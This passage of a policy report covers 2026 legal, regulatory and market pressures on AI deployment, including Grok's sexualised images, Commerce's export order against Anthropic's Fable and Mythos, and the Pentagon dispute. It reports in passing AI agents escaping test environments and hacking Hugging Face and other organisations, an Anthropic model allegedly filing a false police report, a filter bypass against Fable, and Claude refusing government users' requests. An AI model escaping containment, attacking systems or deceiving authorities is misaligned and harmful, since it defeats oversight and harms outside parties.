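OpenAI slowed its training in 2026 without a court order. On 18 August, it said it would take steps to slow training while it adopted new safeguards, because of the Hugging Face attack and a preliminary finding that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run ten days later, according to Not For Private Gain. According to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, Bonta describes another pause in the training of OpenAI's most capable models, which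 the company announced on 25 September and ended on 1 October.

The attorneys general may have influenced these decisions, but in August OpenAI cited the attack and Astra's abilities as its reasons. The September pause ended the day after Bonta served his subpoena, so OpenAI does not seem to have stopped work to satisfy him. The pauses were short, and OpenAI went on to release Astra. The pauses could have delayed the release by a few weeks, or by less if engineers used the time for other work the model needed.

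Four advocacy groups have tried to apply the same statute more widely. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before Bonta sued, they ask for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They cite the attack by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model that allegedly submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. An order against all these developers would avoid giving OpenAI's rivals an advantage. But the groups are private plaintiffs, so unlike Bonta they must show that they themselves lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, and they cannot collect civil penalties.

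## Grok's sexualised images and the SpaceX listing

In January 2026, three Asian governments blocked xAI's chatbot Grok without going to court, whereas the states suing OpenAI must persuade a judge before they can force it to change ChatGPT. xAI restricted the image feature the governments objected to, and all three lifted their blocks within about three weeks. xAI kept releasing models, and in June its new parent, SpaceX, completed what was then the largest initial public offering in history.

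### How Grok reached the stock market inside a rocket company

xAI bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. Users of X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies in public. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk controlled all three companies. Anyone who wanted a stake in SpaceX's rockets or its Starlink internet service now had to take on a share of Grok's legal problems too.

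SpaceX raised $75 billion on 11 June by selling 555.6 million shares at $135 each, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at $160.95, up 19% (Michigan Public, 2026). The banks' option to buy extra shares helped bring the total raised above $85 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Shares of SpaceX Fall Below Price of Wall Street Debut* (2026).

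By mid-July the shares had fallen below $135. They later recovered but were trading at $127.44 on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). International Business Times' *Is It a Good Time to Buy SpaceX Stock?* (2026) attributes the November fall to SpaceX's debt, its heavy spending on AI and a wider sell-off in technology shares. The Grok lawsuits are a less likely cause, since SpaceX had already disclosed them when investors pushed the shares up 19%.

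AI is SpaceX's most expensive business. In the first quarter of 2026, its AI division, which includes X, took in $818 million and made an operating loss of $2.5 billion. The division's capital spending was $7.7 billion, about three-quarters of the company's total. AI revenue rose to $2.56 billion in the second quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Some of the increase probably came from Anthropic, which agreed in May to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, so the increase is weak evidence of Grok's popularity. A business with losses this large depends on investors, and the listing raised far more than the Grok plaintiffs are likely to win.

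### From an editing button to three national blocks

In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures on the site with Grok. Users began asking Grok to undress women in photos or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children.

Satter, Wang and Dastin cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made over 11 days. The group did not determine how many showed real people who had not consented.

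| Date in 2026 | What governments did | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to act, and French ministers report the images to prosecutors | |
| 9 January | | Limit image requests to Grok on X to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok | |
| 12 January | Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation | |
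| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Announce broader restrictions, which also apply to subscribers |
| 15 January | The Philippines announces a block | |
| 21 January | The Philippines agrees to restore access | Promise the Philippines changes to the image tool |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | |
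| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block on conditions | |

X's first restriction, on 9 January, did little to calm its critics. It applied only to free users, who could still make images in the separate Grok app. The British government complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok the next day (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia followed a day later. Both governments said that Grok lacked effective controls against abuse, according to Gulf News' *Malaysia, Indonesia block Musk’s Grok as backlash grows over AI images*. Malaysia's regulator had already sent the companies two notices and objected that their replies relied mainly on users to report abusive images after Grok had made them.

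On 14 January, X said that Grok's account on the site would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X also said it would block users from creating images of people in bikinis or underwear in places where this was illegal, according to SpaceDaily's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026). The Philippines still announced its block on Grok the next day.

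The three governments wanted safeguards and did not insist that xAI withdraw Grok permanently. Malaysia met company representatives on 21 January and restored access after confirming that the company had added protections, according to ContentAsia. Social Media Today reported that Indonesia accepted a letter in which X described "concrete steps" against misuse, but said it could block Grok again if it found more violations. Indonesia's block lasted 22 days and Malaysia's lasted 12.

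The new restrictions did not work reliably. In mid-January, Reuters reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In a second test later that month, it complied with 29 of 43.

Musk also did not give up sexual content in general. According to PC Gamer, he said in March that "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine", Grok's image generator.

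### Which pressure came first

Public complaints and news reports came first, and regulators' demands soon followed. X limited the feature to subscribers a day before any country blocked Grok, so that change was not a response to an actual block. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks may have contributed to the broader restrictions of 14 January. But by then Ofcom had also opened an investigation, and the European Commission had ordered X to preserve documents about Grok. X probably had more to lose in Europe than in Indonesia and Malaysia.

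Lawsuits came too late to explain either change, though the company may have expected them. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI on 15 January over sexualised images of her. The first proposed class action listed in SpaceX's filing dates from 23 January, nine days after X announced the broader restrictions.

Governments and app stores were the only outside parties that could cut off access quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia did so by administrative order, although users could get around a block with a virtual private network. Ofcom would have needed a court order to make internet providers block X. On 9 January, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores, but both apps stayed available.

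None of this visibly slowed xAI's releases. The company launched a new version of its image and video generator in early February, as Indonesia was lifting its block, and a test version of Grok 4.20 later that month. Grok 5 missed its target of early 2026, but Musk had postponed it once before the scandal, so the delay is weak evidence that the scandal slowed the company.

### Investigations, lawsuits and a Dutch court order

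The investigations lasted longer than the blocks. Satter and colleagues reported that in late April authorities in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California were still investigating, and that Musk had ignored a summons from French prosecutors. Ireland's data protection regulator had opened an inquiry in February into Grok's use of Europeans' personal data, including children's. In the United States, Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January and 35 attorneys general wrote a week later to demand stronger safeguards, but neither letter had the force of a court order.

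The Amsterdam District Court went further on 26 March, prohibiting xAI from generating sexualised images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it disobeyed. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, had brought the case. The judges evidently thought an order was still necessary despite the restrictions X had announced ten weeks earlier. But they prohibited only certain images, so xAI could keep offering the rest of Grok.

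SpaceX names three American suits over the images in its registration statement.

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Court | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Jane Doe, for a proposed class | Federal court in California | Damages, surrender of profits and an injunction |
| 16 March | Jane Doe 1 and others, for a proposed class | Federal court in California | The same |
| 24 March | City of Baltimore | Baltimore City Circuit Court | Penalties, an injunction or both |

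The two proposed class actions include claims of strict liability, negligence, nuisance and invasion of privacy. Baltimore relies on its consumer protection ordinances. SpaceX said it would defend itself vigorously, and in August it was still reporting litigation over the images (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*).

SpaceX's accounts suggest that it had not set aside much for these cases. A company records an accrual when it considers a loss probable and can estimate the amount. SpaceX's accrual for all litigation fell from $530 million to $399 million in the first three months of 2026, when the Grok plaintiffs sued. By August it had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026).

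The company does not say how much of the $354 million, if any, is for Grok, and it has other expensive disputes, including a patent case in which Twitter was ordered to pay $172 million. The full amount equals only about four days of the AI division's capital spending in the first quarter.

### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

In its risk factors, SpaceX says that features such as Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry a heightened risk of explicit, nonconsensual or exploitative material. It also warns that Apple or Google could remove its apps, and that regulators could impose sanctions "including loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". The last clause probably refers to the January blocks, though Brazil had also blocked X for more than five weeks in 2024.

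The company does not promise investors that it will remove either mode. It says new laws could force it to "modify, restrict, or discontinue certain features" and could delay or halt the deployment of new systems. It also describes its existing safeguards, such as automated filters, human reviewers, age controls and restrictions in particular countries.

The listing therefore made SpaceX describe the risk, but there is no sign that it made the company change Grok. The new shareholders cannot force SpaceX to make Grok safer, because Musk was due to hold about 82% of the votes after the offering.

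The merger may have given regulators more power over Grok. In April it was unclear whether they could bar all of SpaceX from a market or only xAI, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Brazil's Supreme Court had already frozen Starlink's assets in the country in August 2024 over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. Starlink's division took in $11.4 billion in 2025, more than three times as much as the AI division.

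Fines could also be larger. The European Union can fine a large online platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. On 2025 figures, the maximum would be about $190 million if the Commission counted only the AI division's turnover, and $1.1 billion if it counted all of SpaceX's. But a government that relies on SpaceX for satellite internet or rocket launches may hesitate to punish it over a chatbot. US federal agencies provided about a fifth of the company's revenue in 2025.

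### The gas turbines near Memphis

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, is trying to cut off some of the power xAI uses for its models. xAI opened its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The local grid could not supply enough electricity in time, so the company brought in portable gas turbines and ran them without an air permit. Environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines from the air in spring 2025. That July, the county health department issued a permit for 15.

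xAI installed turbines for a second data centre, Colossus II, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators let the company run mobile turbines there without the usual permit because they considered the turbines temporary. In March 2026, the regulators approved a permit for 41 turbines at the site.

The NAACP sued on 14 April. It alleged that the mobile turbines counted as stationary sources of pollution under the federal Clean Air Act and lacked the proper permits. On 6 May, it asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines. SpaceX said in its June filing that it had obtained the permits but that the outcome of the legal actions was uncertain.

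The NAACP's suit could affect deployment even though it does not concern Grok's output. The NAACP has to show that the turbines needed permits they did not have, and SpaceX could reply that the state had allowed the turbines. To get an order before trial, the NAACP must also meet the usual test for a preliminary injunction. It does not have to prove that a chatbot harmed anyone or overcome the free-speech defence that Character.AI raised.

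SpaceX told investors that an injunction would cut off power "required for the operation of these data centers". Grok would probably stay online, because SpaceX also rents computing capacity from cloud companies. But xAI would have less computing power to divide between current users and training new models, so it might well postpone some training. An order against the turbines could therefore delay a future version of Grok. It could also affect Anthropic if the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX depends on the same power.

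SpaceX kept buying turbines while the dispute continued. In the first quarter of 2026, it agreed to purchases worth $925 million through 2029. On 30 April, 16 days after the NAACP sued, it agreed to spend about $2 billion more on mobile gas turbines and related equipment. It could in principle move these elsewhere if a judge shut down the turbines in Southaven.

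## Government orders that took models off the market

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company switched off its two most advanced models for every customer in the world. It restored them on 1 July, after tightening the safeguards on one of them and promising the government early access to future models. No court had ruled on the order. In the same month, OpenAI held back the public launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

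### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

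Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of these filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one. Politico reported that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

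Commerce used export controls, rules that restrict who may receive a technology. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its less powerful models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

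| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government testing of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the controls and Anthropic disables both models |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a few partners |
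| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |

The government's stated reason was national security. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), officials told Anthropic they had learned of a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, but the letter gave no details. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", when asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler said the government had assessed the risk itself, according to S&P Global (2026).

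### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

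Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That is an odd basis for cutting off civilians in countries such as Britain. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

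It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

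Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds one possible reply from Commerce unconvincing, namely that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on that model's answers. When a company gives a foreigner in the United States a compiled program, export rules do not treat this as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

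### What Anthropic argued and what it conceded

Anthropic complied but disputed the reason for the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Nobody had found a universal method that would unlock the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

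Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

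Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter to get its models back on the market. The filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before. If Anthropic was right that the technique exposed nothing dangerous, the filter barely improved Fable's safety while making it slightly less useful.

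The company also promised to give the government early access to later models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help test them. It would also provide computing power for government research and report serious bypasses quickly. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

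These promises could affect deployment for longer than the withdrawal did. Under Trump's executive order, developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. If the government uses all of that time, each major release could arrive up to a month later, though a company can finish its own testing and prepare the launch in that time.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

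On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch that day. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Both quotations appear in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

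This is unusually good evidence of a delayed deployment because the product was ready, the company had a launch date, and its chief executive said publicly why it missed that date. None of the lawsuits against AI companies has produced a comparable admission.

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote that he could not tell whether the Commerce order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Some facts suggest hostility. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, and Commerce had put no controls on GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said that model could do the same things. But the government also restrained OpenAI's next model within two weeks. Anthropic had itself described an earlier version of Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly, and the security researcher Peter Girnus said that the government had simply believed the company's own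 publicity. Hostility and security concerns may both have played a part.

OpenAI agreed to a request rather than receiving an order as Anthropic did, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Kessler told Congress that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The Center for American Progress therefore says the system amounts to licensing, though the executive order rules out any mandatory licensing requirement.

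The administration reportedly finished its framework for the voluntary system in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covers or who has access to it. That makes it hard to tell whether later releases were late because of the government.

### Why the order worked in days

Commerce could act without first persuading a judge, which a plaintiff who wants a model off the market has to do, and Anthropic would have to challenge the action in court. Because Commerce did not have to win a trial or meet the test for a preliminary injunction, it never had to prove irreparable harm or justify the disruption to Anthropic's customers. Kessler testified that Commerce can send an is-informed letter without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

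Some members of Congress questioned this shortcut in a letter of 18 June, asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

No judge decided whether the order was lawful. The export control statute exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, made arguments of this kind when it sued 11 days after the order. According to The Next Web (2026), the company asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case once access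 returned.

Anthropic could also have sued. In March it had won a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon within weeks of filing, so a court might have moved about as fast as the negotiations did. But if Anthropic had lost, its best models would have stayed off the market, and even if it had won, Commerce could have written a narrower order with better reasons. Ignoring the order in the meantime would have risked criminal charges.

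Anthropic also depends on the government's goodwill. It sells to federal agencies, and it had submitted draft papers for its stock market listing 11 days before the order. Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the listing, and so could investors' fear that the government might switch off Anthropic's models at any time. The planned listing therefore gave the government more leverage over deployment even before investors had bought any shares.

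The order took effect immediately and made Fable 5 unavailable for about 19 days, though customers could still use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. For a few days at the end of June, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's newest flagship was available to the general public. The order also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5 until 30 June, which may have slowed some of the company's research. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such restrictions could help Chinese developers, in which case more Chinese deployment would partly offset the reduction in American deployment.

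### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic used lawsuits to keep selling its models during its dispute with the Pentagon. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using a national security version of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI could choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

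That autumn, the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

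On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

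Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to fight two cases at once (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
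| Early ruling | Judge Rita Lin blocks it on 26 March | Three judges refuse on 8 April to suspend it |
| Main ruling | Lin rules largely for Anthropic on 27 August | A divided panel upholds it on 25 September |
| Who sought further review | The government appealed the March order | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin's March order also halted Trump's ban on federal use of Claude, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed the harms differently, comparing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, MeriTalk reports. The panel still expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, so it heard the case quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to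 Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By August, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he called it a threat. Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and misused the statute. She permanently blocked the designation, according to MeriTalk, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

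In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had not violated the First Amendment, because it excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term and not for its opinions about AI regulation. He also thought the risk was real, since Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had added to the Pentagon's doubts. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

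A central question is whether a supplier that openly limits its product can be a supply-chain risk. The statute before the D.C. Circuit mentions sabotage and malicious functions, but it also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. The majority thought built-in restrictions could create such a risk. Lin considered a different designation but some of the same evidence. She noted that the refusals at one health agency involved Claude's ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

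Lin has the better argument about sabotage, because the government produced no evidence that Anthropic would tamper with its models. But an army has a legitimate reason not to buy software that might refuse an order in combat, as Lin accepted. Whether the Pentagon may also stop its contractors from using Claude on defence work is a harder question, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets it do so.

MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government argues the designations are separate actions under different statutes. Lin's ruling so far as it goes therefore protects Anthropic's other business but does not get Claude back into the Pentagon. Nolan reports that by late October Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case and had warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation whatever the outcome.

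The designation reduced the use of Claude, but the Pentagon was not trying to slow AI. It wanted to use a frontier model more widely than the developer would allow. It also had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which signed its own contract for classified systems.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

Sobhan reports that the June order alarmed some European lawmakers, who called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch". But a European regulator had already used a similar power against an American company. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order that immediately barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT without processing that data, so it blocked the service in Italy.

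The authority objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, had not told people what it did with the data, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT could also produce false information about people. Less than two weeks before the order, a fault had exposed some users' payment details and the titles of their conversations.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block. OpenAI had explained more clearly how it used personal data and given Europeans a form to object to their data being used in training. It also let people ask to have false information about themselves deleted, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. The authority wanted a stronger age-checking system later. OpenAI did not have to retrain or retire a model, and ChatGPT stayed available in other countries during the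 block.

The block was a little longer than the suspension of Fable 5 and Indonesia's block of Grok. In all three cases the company was losing users every day, which gave it a strong reason to negotiate, and the regulator accepted new safeguards as enough.

### The European Commission's new powers

Italy relied on privacy law, but the European Union's AI Act now regulates the models themselves. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. It can then tell the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

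If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For a company with steady revenue, 3% is about 11 days' revenue. It would be even less for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because the fine is based on the previous year's turnover. The fine alone would not deter Anthropic much, but losing access to European customers would cost it far more.

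The Commission may soon test these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, as in the attack on Hugging Face. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

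Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If this argument succeeds, the Commission could still regulate the finished models but would have little power over the experiments in which the agents escaped.

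The Commission has two possible replies. The first is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real organisations. The companies could answer that they meant to test the agents in isolation and that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. The second, better reply is that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's development. That duty would mean little if all development were exempt, but it is less clear that it applies to an unreleased model.

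An investigation would not by itself take a model off the market, and the Commission is usually slower than Lutnick was. It opened an investigation of X under its online platform rules in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. Before fining an AI developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts. A developer that wants to avoid a long dispute may offer changes much earlier, as OpenAI did in Italy.

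## Public pressure and the Anthropic and OpenAI listings

In September 2026, public alarm about AI rose sharply while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. No court ordered either company to slow down. OpenAI postponed its listing and Anthropic completed its own in November, but both kept releasing more capable models.

### The alarm of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in the week of 7 September. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that one of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, and raises the question of how either company's lawyers would word such a risk in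 a prospectus.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies supported him. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) describes mixed reactions from policymakers. People outside the industry had been asking for a pause since 2023, but this request came from executives who could slow their own companies.

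### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman told Fortune that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given "everything happening with safety". He ruled out a listing in 2026 and said OpenAI first had to work out what safety and alignment would require and how companies and governments could cooperate.

But OpenAI had been considering a delay since June, before its agents attacked Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned. Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). Advisers were reportedly also worried about volatile technology shares. OpenAI had not set a date or held investor meetings, but shares in SoftBank, one of its largest backers, fell by as much as 13% on news of the possible delay.

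The wish for a $1 trillion valuation only partly explains the decision in September. A company that can raise tens of billions of dollars privately can also wait to list. By mid-September, investors had offered to invest in OpenAI at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's asking price had risen too, as it now thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. One person familiar with the talks said the extra money could let the company put off its listing by one or two quarters.

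OpenAI then found the private money harder to raise than it had expected. It first sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered its targets to at most $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had secured about $11 billion by the start of December, and one financial adviser said that no wealthy clients were interested, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

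OpenAI discovered this shortfall after Altman made his decision, so it cannot have been the cause. If anything, a company that runs short of private money has a reason to list sooner. But the shortfall suggests that an autumn listing would have priced OpenAI lower than Altman wanted.

Safety probably did contribute to the delay, but perhaps because a frightened public makes it harder to sell shares, which is not what Altman's words imply. OpenAI would also have had to describe in its prospectus the Hugging Face attack and the 42-state investigation that became public in June. Altman's explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had said what safety work it must finish before listing, but the timetable reported in December was tied to fundraising.

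The delay to the listing did not carry over to OpenAI's products.

| Date in 2026 | Listing and fundraising | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| June | OpenAI submits its draft listing papers and considers waiting until 2027 | GPT-5.6, to a few partners |
| 10 September | | A version of ChatGPT for financial firms, running on the new GPT-6 Astra |
| 11 September | Altman rules out a listing in 2026 | |
| Later in September | OpenAI seeks $30 billion from private investors | |
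| During September | | Dots, for subscribers on more expensive plans |
| By 17 November | | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 1 December | News reports put the listing in the first half of 2027 | |
| 2 December | | Dots, for subscribers who pay $20 a month |

Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's accounts, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). They act with less supervision than a chatbot, so a cautious company could easily have held them back. OpenAI did pause training its most capable models for about a week from 25 September, two weeks after the calls to slow down. The calls may have contributed to that pause, but GPT-6 Astra was already on sale.

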